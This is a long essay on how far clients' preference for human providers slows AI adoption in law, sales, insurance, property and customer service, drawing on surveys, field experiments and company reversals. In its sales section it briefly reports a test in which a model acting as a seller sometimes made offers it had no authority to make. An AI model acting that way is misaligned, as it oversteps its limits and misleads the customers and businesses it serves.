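Curl and colleagues argue that AI will not, by default, help clients get the results they want for less money, however good it becomes at legal tasks. Even if AI makes outputs such as motions and contracts cheaper, outcomes such as a settled dispute may not become cheaper, because legal practice is regulated, disputes are adversarial, and people need time to understand what they are deciding.

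The adversarial part works like an arms race. Suppose two companies each spend $1 million on a lawsuit and AI halves the cost of every motion. If both file twice as many motions, they still spend $1 million each and their chances of winning are unchanged. Law firms that bill by the hour have little reason to file fewer. Curl and colleagues note that average yearly litigation costs at the 200 largest American companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, even though the digitisation of documents should have made discovery cheaper. Contracts show a similar pattern, as merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016.

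Even if the arms race ended, judges would still have to read and decide cases. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Courts could delegate more decisions to assistants or AI, but they want people to keep a real part in judging. They present this as a value judgement, not a prediction.

However, an arms race requires both sides to have the money to fight, and in many disputes only one does. A debt defendant who would have lost by default gains a great deal from filing any answer, even if the collector then works harder. Other legal work, such as writing a will, involves no opponent, as Curl and colleagues accept. Their evidence on discovery is also weaker than it looks, because costs rose while the volume of email was multiplying and before any court had approved predictive coding. Abramowicz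 (2026) adds that procedure depends on what lawyers cost. If legal work became cheaper, judges could let more cases go to a full trial instead of deciding them early, and clients might then spend as much as before but get a fuller hearing.

An arms race between opposing lawyers should also speed up adoption, since a lawyer whose opponent uses AI can hardly do without it. Forecasters could therefore expect AI to do most legal drafting early but add little to the value of legal services. Neither expectation depends on whether clients like dealing with a person.

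### Corporate clients now ask for AI

Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents worked at firms that used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, which sells document review software, 52% of in-house lawyers used generative AI, up from 23%, and 64% expected to depend less on outside law firms.

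Newer reports suggest this expectation is coming true. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI DIY* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes companies that increasingly use AI to do legal work in-house. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports a survey by DISCO, another software seller, in which clients were pressing lawyers to use AI.

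Banks have no legal software to sell, so their demands are better evidence. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi are pressing their outside lawyers to share the savings from AI. Citi has started to make firms bid for work and state how much they save with AI, according to a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese finance site 金融界 summarised in *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026). British companies are making similar demands. In Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), their chief lawyers warn that firms that keep the savings risk losing work.

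Companies that employ their own lawyers now encourage law firms to adopt AI, and a best guess is that their preferences cause no delay. They buy legal work constantly and can judge its quality, whereas a family that hires a solicitor once in ten years has to rely on trust. The companies still want a lawyer to answer for the result, so they are asking for a cheaper service that combines AI with lawyers.

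Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to resist AI. Thyagarajan (2026), in *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time*, quotes the chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, who believes AI could do a junior lawyer's seven-hour task in ten minutes. At $400 an hour, the bill would fall from $2,800 to $67. A firm can avoid that loss by finding more work, and The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) describes a report by Clio, a maker of law firm software, in which AI was raising billable hours. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Promise for Clients Isn't Lower Bills, It's Better Outcomes* argues that routine, high-volume work will get cheaper, but that an hourly bill doesn't show the value of better judgement. Citi's head of legal affairs expects the cost of each deal to fall sharply and believes the bank's new arrangements could be in place within a year. By late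 2027, Citi's legal bills should show whether its lawyers have passed on the savings.

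## Sales and brokerage: travel, insurance, property and business buying

In most American states only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, but since the late 1990s anyone has been free to book a flight, trade shares, buy car insurance or advertise a house online. The internet reached travel agents, stockbrokers, insurance agents, estate agents and business-to-business sales representatives at about the same time. It affected them very differently, probably because they differed in what they sold, who paid them and how much their clients wanted to deal with a person.

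### Five occupations after the web arrived

The latest counts for travel, insurance and property come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents*, *Insurance Sales Agents* and *Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents*. All the figures below include self-employed people.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2000 | Latest count | Change | Change per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 135,000 | 61,500 (2025) | −54% | −62% |
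| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives | 1.8 million | 1.6 million (2024) | About −11% | About −26% |
| Estate agents and brokers | 432,000 | 532,200 (2024) | +23% | +2% |
| Stockbrokers and other financial sales agents | 367,000 | About 500,000 (2024) | About +36% | About +13% |
| Insurance agents | 378,000 | 572,600 (2025) | +51% | +25% |

Expedia and Travelocity began selling travel online in 1996, and the number of travel agents soon fell fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* lists 124,030 agents in 2000 and 90,500 by May 2004, counting employees only. The web was one cause, but the attacks of September 2001 also cut air travel. The Bureau estimates that travel agencies' output fell by 13.1% that year and their staff's hours by 7.0%. In 2002 output fell by only 0.4% but hours fell by 13.2%. Over the two years, agencies lost about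 13% of their business and 19% of their hours. The lost business accounts for roughly two thirds of the lost hours, though some of that business had moved to airlines' own websites.

Vault describes how airlines also stopped paying agencies a standard commission. Before that, travellers paid the same fare with or without an agent, so the agent's help seemed free. Agencies that lost the commission began charging a fee, which clients booking a simple return flight had little reason to pay. Clients' earlier loyalty is weak evidence of a human premium because it had cost them nothing.

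Forecasters missed the first steep fall in travel agents' jobs, but a later forecast was closer. In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected these jobs to grow by about 3% by 2010. Instead they fell by 39%, to 82,800. The bureau later predicted a 12% drop between 2014, when there were 74,100 agents, and 2024, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. The number had fallen by 17% by 2025, after a pandemic that the forecast had not included. The bureau now expects no change by 2035, because some travellers still want advice on unusual destinations and someone to call when a trip goes wrong. Travel Market Report's *Travel Agents* suggests that the official figures miss a growing number of independent contractors, so they may understate how many agents are left.

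Stockbrokers lost the job of taking orders but kept their clients. Until 1975 American brokers charged fixed commissions, so investors who wanted no advice paid for it anyway. Regulators abolished the fixed rates that May, and discount brokers such as Charles Schwab began offering cheap trades without advice. Online trading followed in the mid-1990s, and by 1999 individual investors were placing a quarter or more of their trades online. Merrill Lynch, whose brokers depended on commissions, did not offer online trading until that year. The number of broker jobs still rose, because brokers moved into managing portfolios for an annual fee, much as bank tellers moved into selling loans. Investors gave up phoning in orders within about ten years, but many kept paying for advice.

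The number of American insurance agents grew by a fifth in the seven years after 2018, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 475,900, although many clients were researching and buying policies online. The bureau attributes the growth to the many customers who lack the time or expertise to compare policies. Agents must also hold a state licence. Most earn commission from the insurer, and most states forbid them to pass part of it back to the client, so someone who needs little help can't ask for a discount. Life insurance also depends heavily on persuasion, since few people plan for their own death until someone raises the subject. In Britain, by contrast, price-comparison websites sell most new car insurance policies. Car insurance is a standard product that drivers renew every year, and British drivers evidently don't need a person to help them choose it.

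Buyers have been able to browse houses online since the late 1990s, yet more of them now use an agent. According to the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, 69% of American buyers bought through an agent in 2001, and 88% have done so in recent years. The seller traditionally paid both agents out of the sale price, so a buyer who went without one had no obvious saving. The commission, which at 5.5% comes to $22,000 on a $400,000 house, is therefore a poor measure of how much buyers value a human agent. Since August 2024, after a legal settlement, buyers have had to agree their agent's fee in writing before touring a house, though sellers may still cover it. If the 88% figure starts to fall over the next few years, the old commission rules were probably keeping buyers with agents.

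For sellers, the best evidence comes from Madison, Wisconsin, where a cheap website let owners advertise their own homes. *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, 2009) found that the website's users got about the same price as sellers with an agent, before counting the commission they saved. The website's market share grew quickly, then levelled off after two years. That may reflect client preference, but it may also reflect the website's weaker results, since houses listed there took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Most people sell a house only once in ten years or so and have little chance to learn from experience, so many may pay the commission to avoid a costly mistake.

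### When the seller wants the relationship more than the buyer

Sales representatives usually seek out their customers, whereas patients go to doctors. A doctor with a full waiting room loses little if someone with a rash asks a chatbot instead, and has a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. A representative on commission loses income when a customer buys elsewhere, and so has a reason to sell the employer's product even if a rival's would suit the customer better.

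An estate agent's interests can differ widely from a client's. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents selling their own homes kept them on the market about ten days longer than clients' homes and sold them for about 4% more. An extra $10,000 on the price is worth over $9,000 to the owner but perhaps $150 to the agent, after splitting the commission with the other agent and both their firms. The agent therefore has little reason to wait for a better offer on a client's house.

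Companies employ sales representatives to bring in sales, so buyers' feelings about them matter only if they affect revenue. Suppose a representative costs $150,000 a year and the company earns 30 cents on each extra dollar of sales. The representative has to bring in $500,000 in extra sales a year to break even. Software that brought in only $400,000 but cost $5,000 a year would earn the company $115,000 more than a representative who broke even. Buyers who prefer a person slow automation only if they buy less or move to a competitor that still sends one. In medicine, patients' reluctance can delay the adoption of a machine even when it does the job as well as a doctor.

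AI gives buyers a way to avoid the seller altogether. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an assistant that helps the buyer compare options, including not buying, from an agent that works for the merchant. In 56 conversations where someone explicitly wanted to buy something, 24 of the chatbot's first replies contained a recommendation, but none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The paper also cites experiments in which buyers offered less for an AI's recommendation when its profit motive was obvious. In a small test of five invented purchases, a model told to act as a seller proposed a next step all five times, compared with twice as a general assistant. As a seller, it picked the right product three times, no more often than as an assistant, and sometimes made offers it had no authority to make. A buyer who knows this has a reason to consult an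 independent AI before talking to any seller, human or AI.

Business buyers increasingly say they would rather not deal with a representative. Gartner, a research company that advises sales managers, surveyed 632 buyers in 2024 and found that 61% preferred to buy without one (*Sales Survey Finds 61% of B2B Buyers Prefer a Rep-Free Buying Experience*, 2025). It also found that 73% actively avoid suppliers who send them irrelevant messages. A year later, 67% preferred to buy without a representative, and 45% had used AI in a recent purchase (Gartner, 2026). A six-point gap would rarely arise by chance between two samples of this size, but two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

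In results from the same survey released in May, however, Gartner (2026) reported that 69% of buyers prefer to check AI's answers with a sales representative. Representatives were still the most important source of information when buyers were researching a need, choosing a supplier and finalising the purchase. Buyers were almost evenly split on whether representatives (49%) or AI (51%) were more likely to give them misleading information, so they may be looking less for honesty than for someone who can commit the supplier to a delivery date and take the blame if it slips.

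Gartner also predicts that by 2030 three quarters of business buyers will prefer sales experiences that put human interaction ahead of AI, according to destinationCRM's *Buyers Are Pushing Back Against AI* (2025). That is compatible with the 67% who want no representative, because the two questions offer different alternatives. A purchasing manager may prefer a good website to a representative and a representative to a chatbot. A forecaster who used only one of these figures would get the wrong answer about AI agents, which could work like a website for a routine reorder and like a representative for a difficult one. Both figures are also stated preferences, and employment of wholesale and manufacturing representatives has fallen by about a quarter relative to population since 2000, much less than the survey answers might suggest.

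The table below gives rough estimates of how many years clients' preference for a person has added in each market.

| Service | Online self-service from | When most clients used it | What kept others with a person | Best guess of delay due to preference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | 1996 | About 2007 to 2010 | Complex trips, help when plans fail | 2 years | 0 to 5 years |
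| Placing share orders | Mid-1990s | Early to mid-2000s | Advice that came with the order | 1 year | 0 to 4 years |
| Insurance | Late 1990s | Varies by product and country | Complexity, persuasion, commission rules | 5 years | 0 to 15 years |
| Buying or selling a home | Late 1990s | Not yet | A rare and expensive purchase, commission rules | 5 years | 0 years to never |
| Business purchasing | Late 1990s | Not yet for complex purchases | Complexity, accountability, sellers' own efforts | 3 years | 0 to 10 years |

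The figure for travel is low because clients left quickly once agents began charging them. For insurance and property, the best guess is that client preference accounts for about a fifth of the time since self-service arrived, but nobody has run the price experiment that would settle it.

### Ozimek's argument from jobs that survived

The economist Adam Ozimek is more optimistic about such jobs. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, he points out that people still do many jobs that machines could have taken over long ago, and concludes that customers want what he calls the human touch. The player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013 but still employ 1.9 million waiters.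 His sales examples include 67,500 travel agents, more than half a million insurance agents and 1.6 million wholesale and manufacturing representatives.

Ozimek also expects demand for human service to rise with income, since richer people eat at restaurants with more attentive staff and buy watches and suits from trained salespeople. He argues that if AI makes everyone richer, people will spend more on such things, and that will replace some of the jobs lost to AI. He accepts that lower prices or higher quality can outweigh the preference for human service, as happened when recorded sound replaced the musicians who accompanied silent films.

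The survival of a job shows that some customers still want a person, or have to use one, but not how many. A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. Even that understates the change, because nearly all the music people now hear is recorded. As with bank tellers, the number of jobs is a poor guide to how much of the work machines now do.

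Ozimek's figure of 67,500 travel agents gives his argument little support, since there were 135,000 in 2000. Waiters are also a poor example, because a tablet can take an order but can't carry the plates. Insurance agents support his argument better, because their numbers have grown faster than the population. But licensing, commission rules and increasingly complex policies could each produce that growth even if customers had no fondness for agents.

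Counts of property brokers and agents are comparable only if they come from the same source. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that excludes the self-employed found 41,070 brokers and 157,630 sales agents in 2025, fewer than 200,000 in all. The total on a broader measure was 532,200 in 2024. Comparing the narrow count with the 432,000 of 2000 would wrongly suggest that the web had halved the profession.

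Existing-home sales per agent in the US fell from about twelve in 2000 to fewer than eight in 2024, and total sales fell from about 5.2 million to about 4.1 million. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Real Estate Brokers and Sales Agents* gives 444,100 agents in 2016, so most of the growth in agents came after that, while sales were falling. The growth shows that the job is easy to enter and the commissions are attractive, but it is little evidence of whether clients want more human contact.

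Two more measurements would bring the comparison closer to what Ozimek wants to know. The first is the share of transactions that go through a person. In travel, that share fell much faster than the number of agents suggests if the remaining agents concentrate on expensive trips. The second is what clients choose when they can see separately what the person's service costs, as air travellers could once agencies charged fees. Without the second measurement, a high share of transactions through a person may only mean that someone else is paying for the service.

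In the podcast interview *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), Ozimek says that the human touch is hard to quantify because it varies so much between jobs, and that he has no data for his claim that people who buy nicer things deal with better salespeople. His prediction about income also fails for at least one service, since richer American households use bank tellers less than poorer ones. The human touch may be a luxury in a restaurant, where the service is part of the pleasure, but a nuisance on an errand.

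### AI sales agents in field experiments

Experiments with AI sales agents avoid most of these problems because they measure what customers buy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments run in 2023 and 2024 on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. The comparison group had no live help, so the result shows the value of offering some live help, but not whether a human would have sold more. AI-written product descriptions and better search raised sales by 2% to 3%, and advertising text had no detectable effect. Sales rose because more people bought, not because orders were larger, and customers did not return more goods. Newer and less active customers responded most.

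The trial by Tannenbaum did include human sellers, and its AI agent, Javo, matched them among visitors who started a conversation. Customer satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with Javo and 4.43 with the human staff, and the margin of error on the difference in purchases ran from 5% below the human staff to 6% above. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. It also turned 21.6% more conversations into sales than GPT-5.2, a leading general model at the time, when both had the same tools and nearly the same instructions. Training on sales conversations seems to account for much of this gap. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for the human staff and 61% for GPT-5.2.

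The human sellers in the trial were typical live-chat staff with a median of about two years in the job, selling furniture, beauty products and holiday stays. In a separate test with simulated customers, people with at least five years' sales experience scored 6.88 out of 10 and Javo scored 7.01. The software can therefore perform about as well as experienced sellers in a short text conversation. The trial is weaker evidence on insurance or business contracts, where a sale may take months. On the financial advice sites, the agent could only explain services and book appointments with a person.

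Earlier AI sellers did worse because they lacked skill. UBC's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a study of livestream shopping in China, where a presenter shows products on video and viewers buy as they watch. Among 328 products at a fashion retailer, those with a human presenter sold much better than those with none, while those with an AI-generated presenter sold barely better. At a second retailer, the researchers improved the AI presenter one feature at a time. Letting it answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%, and only this change brought it level with human presenters. A more human voice and face helped less. In another livestream experiment, an AI assistant that answered shoppers' questions alongside the human presenter raised sales by 3% and cut returns by about 13%, which suggests that better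 information led to better choices.

If viewers had mainly wanted a human being, a better voice and face should have mattered more than prompt answers. These are small purchases, though, and a viewer has no relationship with the presenter to lose. The experiments suggest that customers place almost no extra value on a human seller when they buy a coat or a hotel room from a stranger, but they don't measure that value for a factory owner who has bought machine parts from the same representative for fifteen years.

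In business sales, companies have so far used AI mostly to help representatives or to reach customers whom no representative had time for. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes software that follows sales calls live and determines when to end them. This could raise expected sales by more than 30% because salespeople tend to persist too long. SaaStr's *PayPal put Agentforce on 8000 leads a month* describes how the payments company used an AI agent to contact potential customers whom its 200 representatives were never going to call. The share who agreed to a meeting was about 50% higher than the representatives had achieved alone. PayPal did not assign customers at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. The AI made the first contact and a person took the meeting, so PayPal could sell more without asking any buyer to give up a representative.

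## What people and firms do now when AI can provide the service

Most of the evidence so far covers one trade at a time. Researchers and pollsters have also asked people about AI services in general, and some have watched what people choose when money or a job depends on it. People are usually much more hostile to AI in their answers than in their choices.

### What people tell pollsters

Disapproval of AI is a poor guide to who will use it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of these, 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect a negative effect, at 48%. Yet younger people use chatbots most, and 57%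 of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

Pew (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how. Four in ten said they were not at all likely to start within a year. That is about a fifth of all adults, but it may not be a ceiling on adoption, because a year is a short time. Another 21% of non-users, or about 11% of all adults, said they were at least somewhat likely to start. If they all do, about 60% of adults will be using chatbots by early 2027, which would continue the pace of growth since 2024.

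Pew also found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, though most of them presumably still see a doctor or talk to their friends.

Polls about customer service appear more decisive. AnswerConnect (2026), which sells human telephone answering, polled 6,000 consumers in the United States, Britain and Canada and found that 85% would rather speak to a real person than to an AI when they contact a business, while 5% preferred the AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, describes a poll of 1,001 American adults conducted for Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. About 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

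The same person could give both answers. A woman whose parcel has gone missing might tell a pollster she would rather talk to a person than an AI, because the last bot she dealt with didn't understand her. She might also say she would accept a system that finds the parcel nine times out of ten. AnswerConnect and Parloa each paid for a question that suited them. AnswerConnect's didn't specify how good the AI was, so respondents had to guess, while Parloa's specified how good it was but didn't offer a person as an alternative.

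Parloa's other results suggest that poor quality accounts for much of the dislike. Only 13.6% of respondents trusted AI with complex requests, and the most common top complaint was a bot that didn't understand them (25.9%), ahead of long waits (22.8%). Neither company's 85% measures a human premium, because neither question attached a price or a wait to choosing a person. A better question would ask whether the woman would wait 20 minutes for a person if an AI could serve her in three. If the AI fails one time in ten and she then has to wait for the person anyway, using it takes her about five minutes on average. If she still chooses the person, she gives up an average of about 15 minutes to do so.

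Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the job better than people at a lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, only about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single job is rough.

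Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever its benefits. Respondents rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists even if the AI was better and cheaper. They also objected to AI in some jobs it could probably do well, such as fraud examination, but would have accepted more automation of cashiers than AI could yet deliver. People's opinions about who should do a job can differ from their choices as clients, however. Someone who opposes AI priests may never go to church, and someone who objects to AI therapists in principle may still confide in a chatbot.

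Some opposition to AI seems unlikely to fade as the technology improves. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most American opponents of AI said their views would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines and found that writers moralised AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. The example of food suggests that such convictions may have little effect on what people buy. Americans have eaten genetically modified ingredients since the 1990s, often without knowing it. Many clients likewise won't know how much of their adviser's work an AI has done.

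### Choices with money or a job at stake

Older experiments suggested that people would avoid a machine once they knew it was one. In a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues on more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, purchases collapsed when a chatbot disclosed its identity. The customers had not asked for the call, and the chatbot followed a tight script. Two newer experiments varied what people knew about who had made a product and found no effect on what they would pay.

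Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market in computer games with 1,025 American participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Buyers then bid real money to play them, under a payment rule that gave them no reason to misstate what a game was worth to them. In the first study, they bid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by amateurs. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

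The researchers told only some buyers whether a person or the AI had designed each game. The AI's games led the human ones by 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and by 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference well within the range of chance. Buyers who weren't told could not guess either, and put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateur designers predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professional designers predicted 17 cents less.

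Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared stated and revealed preferences in the same people. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4, told half of them that an AI had written it, and let the rest believe it was by a published author. Readers then bid part of a 50-cent bonus and some minutes of typing work to read the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, but their bids were only about 1% lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards, 36.6% of all readers said they would pay more for human writing. Even in this group, those who knew about the AI had bid about the same as those who didn't.

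These experiments involved small sums and compared people who saw different labels, so no reader had to choose between a human author and an AI. A direct choice may bring out a preference that separate bids do not. In the study by Wenger and colleagues, for example, participants picked replies marked as human even though they rated the AI's higher.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company on 70,884 applications from people in the Philippines for entry-level customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Of the applicants who chose, 78% picked the AI.

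Convenience probably explains much of this result. The AI could interview people as soon as they received the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. Remote applicants chose the AI 82% of the time, compared with 69% for walk-in applicants, who probably had less to gain from flexible timing. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that some applicants may have expected a fairer or more standardised interview. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of those assigned to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those assigned to a person. Even among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer.

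Among applicants whom the researchers assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a person, and more of them were still in the job a month later. They rated the interview as less natural but were just as likely to recommend the company. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, found that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Like the game designers, the recruiters overestimated the value of their own part in the work, and about 60% of them had forecast that the AI interviews would be worse.

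About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. In AnswerConnect's poll, 31% of consumers said they would hang up on one. The two groups differ in country and circumstances, and someone who needs a job has more reason to stay on the line than someone querying a bill. The 5% is still useful because those applicants acted on their dislike even though it put them at some disadvantage. *Better Together* (2025) reports that on another recruitment platform, 75% of the candidates invited to an AI interview never completed it. But that study had no human interviews for comparison, and whether candidates finished seemed to depend mostly on how keen they were to find a job.

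Applicants differ from clients, however. They pay nothing, they want to make a good impression, and in the Philippine experiment a person still judged them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an AI's rejection if a human manager had reviewed it. The Philippine applicants accepted a service in which software talked to them and a person made the decision, the reverse of the usual hybrid. A bank could similarly have an AI take a borrower's application and make a named officer responsible for the outcome.

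### Where a human provider adds value, and where one puts clients off

Buyers pay more for human work in some markets. Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bids for a human-made print were 44% higher when only one copy existed than when there were many. For prints made with AI, they were 21% higher. Imas and Mandel conclude that AI involvement makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies exist.

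Those percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not the human premium. If buyers valued ordinary copies of the two prints equally, the only copy of a human-made print would be worth about 19% more than the only copy of an AI one (1.44 divided by 1.21). In the delay formula, a client with a 19% premium switches nine months late if the AI's price halves every three years. Imas expects human involvement to add value in teaching, nursing and therapy as well as in art. That may be right, but few people want a mortgage for its exclusivity.

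Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, published in 2021, in which participants choosing glasses preferred machine-made lenses but human-made frames. They were also more willing to let a robot remove a tattoo than apply one, even though the researchers told them the results would match a person's. They wanted human work most where the product expressed something about themselves. Most banking, medical and legal work is more like the lenses, because clients mainly want it done correctly.

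People sometimes prefer an AI adviser to a human one. Vereckey reports three experiments in which Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang described human and AI advisers as similarly competent. Most participants preferred the human and would pay more for one, but the preference reversed when the problem was embarrassing, such as frivolous credit card debt or malware from an adult website. Embarrassed clients tended to prefer the AI even when they thought the human was more competent. Participants also preferred the AI when the researchers described it as the better adviser.

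This weakens the argument that a relationship gives a human adviser better information. The baker's loan officer of six years may know her business well, but she may tell an AI adviser sooner than she tells him that she has stopped paying her suppliers. A bank that wanted clients to accept AI might therefore do better to start with debt problems than with pensions, although debt seems the more sensitive subject.

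Letting an AI act on your behalf is a bigger step than confiding in one. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had already used AI about tasks an AI agent might carry out. Each person considered nine of the 45 tasks, one from each area of life. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than mental health, physical health or professional tasks. People who trusted the agent, expected to save money or had used AI for the same task before wanted more automation, while those who feared losing the satisfaction of doing a task themselves wanted less. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found no separate effect of privacy concerns.

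Many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. Their readiness to delegate travel matches what clients did once travel agencies began to charge fees. But the survey's questions were hypothetical, and its finding about earlier use has two possible explanations. Using AI for a task may make people more comfortable with it, in which case willingness should grow as AI spreads. Or the most willing people may have tried it first, in which case the remaining clients will be harder to persuade.

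### Why some firms brought people back

Several firms have replaced staff with AI and then changed course. *The Doorman Fallacy* (Petridis, 2026) takes its name from an example by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door saves his wages but loses the person who reassured guests, hailed taxis and kept troublemakers out. The hotel makes this mistake because it misunderstands the job. Guests miss what the doorman did even if they have no objection to machines.

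Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In early 2024 its chief executive said that its AI assistant handled about three quarters of customer service chats and did the work of 700 agents. The company froze hiring, and its workforce shrank by about 22%. In 2025 it began to hire human agents again, and the chief executive conceded that the AI was cheaper but gave worse results, so quality seems to have driven this partial reversal. Klarna kept the assistant, and late in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

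Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after it introduced a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and team leaders had to answer phones. While a challenge was pending at Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank withdrew the cuts, called them an error and apologised. The bank had misjudged its workload, and the union put pressure on it to reverse the cuts. If calls did rise, the bot may have failed to solve problems, or customers may have refused to use it, but it isn't clear from the public dispute which happened.

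The best evidence that customers prefer human contact comes from Starbucks. Imas describes how the chain tried to run its shops with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began to employ more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. But better seats don't add human contact, and extra baristas also shorten the queue, so customers may have wanted a pleasant café more than a conversation. Even if they did want the contact, what people want from a café or restaurant is a poor guide to what they want from a bank.

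| Firm | What it brought back | Likely role of quality | Likely role of customers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Human customer service agents | Main cause | Small |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 jobs | Probable, through calls the bot didn't resolve | Unclear |
| Starbucks | More baristas per shop | Some, through faster or better service | Probably large |

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common. Petridis cites the staffing firm Robert Half, which found that 32% of American hiring managers who had cut roles mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or similar ones, rising to 44% in finance. Robert Half earns money when firms hire, and by its own figures most of these managers had not rehired. Clients' attachment to their bankers could explain the higher rate in finance, but so could stricter rules and more costly errors.

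Other firms automated the routine part of a service and kept people for the rest. IBM's assistant handles 94% of employees' routine personnel queries, about matters such as holidays and payslips, and people deal with disputes and difficult decisions. The employees can't take their queries elsewhere, so IBM's success is weak evidence of how clients who can would respond.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Customers who know that a company must honour what its AI promises have one less reason to ask for a person.

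The cause of a reversal matters for forecasts because firms can fix poor AI service. If Klarna rehired mainly because the AI of 2024 was not good enough, it should automate more as models improve, and the failed attempt will have delayed it by a year or two. If customers wanted people regardless, its human staff should stop shrinking at some level even when the AI solves problems as well as they do. Klarna's staffing over the next two years will therefore be better evidence of the cause than its change of course in 2025.

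### AI in the office and AI in front of the client

Office-based industries built on client relationships do not use AI less than other industries, which is evidence against clients' attachment to people being the main brake on adoption. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks about their use of AI. In August 2025, 9.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, up from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023. About a quarter of firms in the information sector, which includes software and media, used it, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Finance was above average, as were professional services, which include law and accounting.

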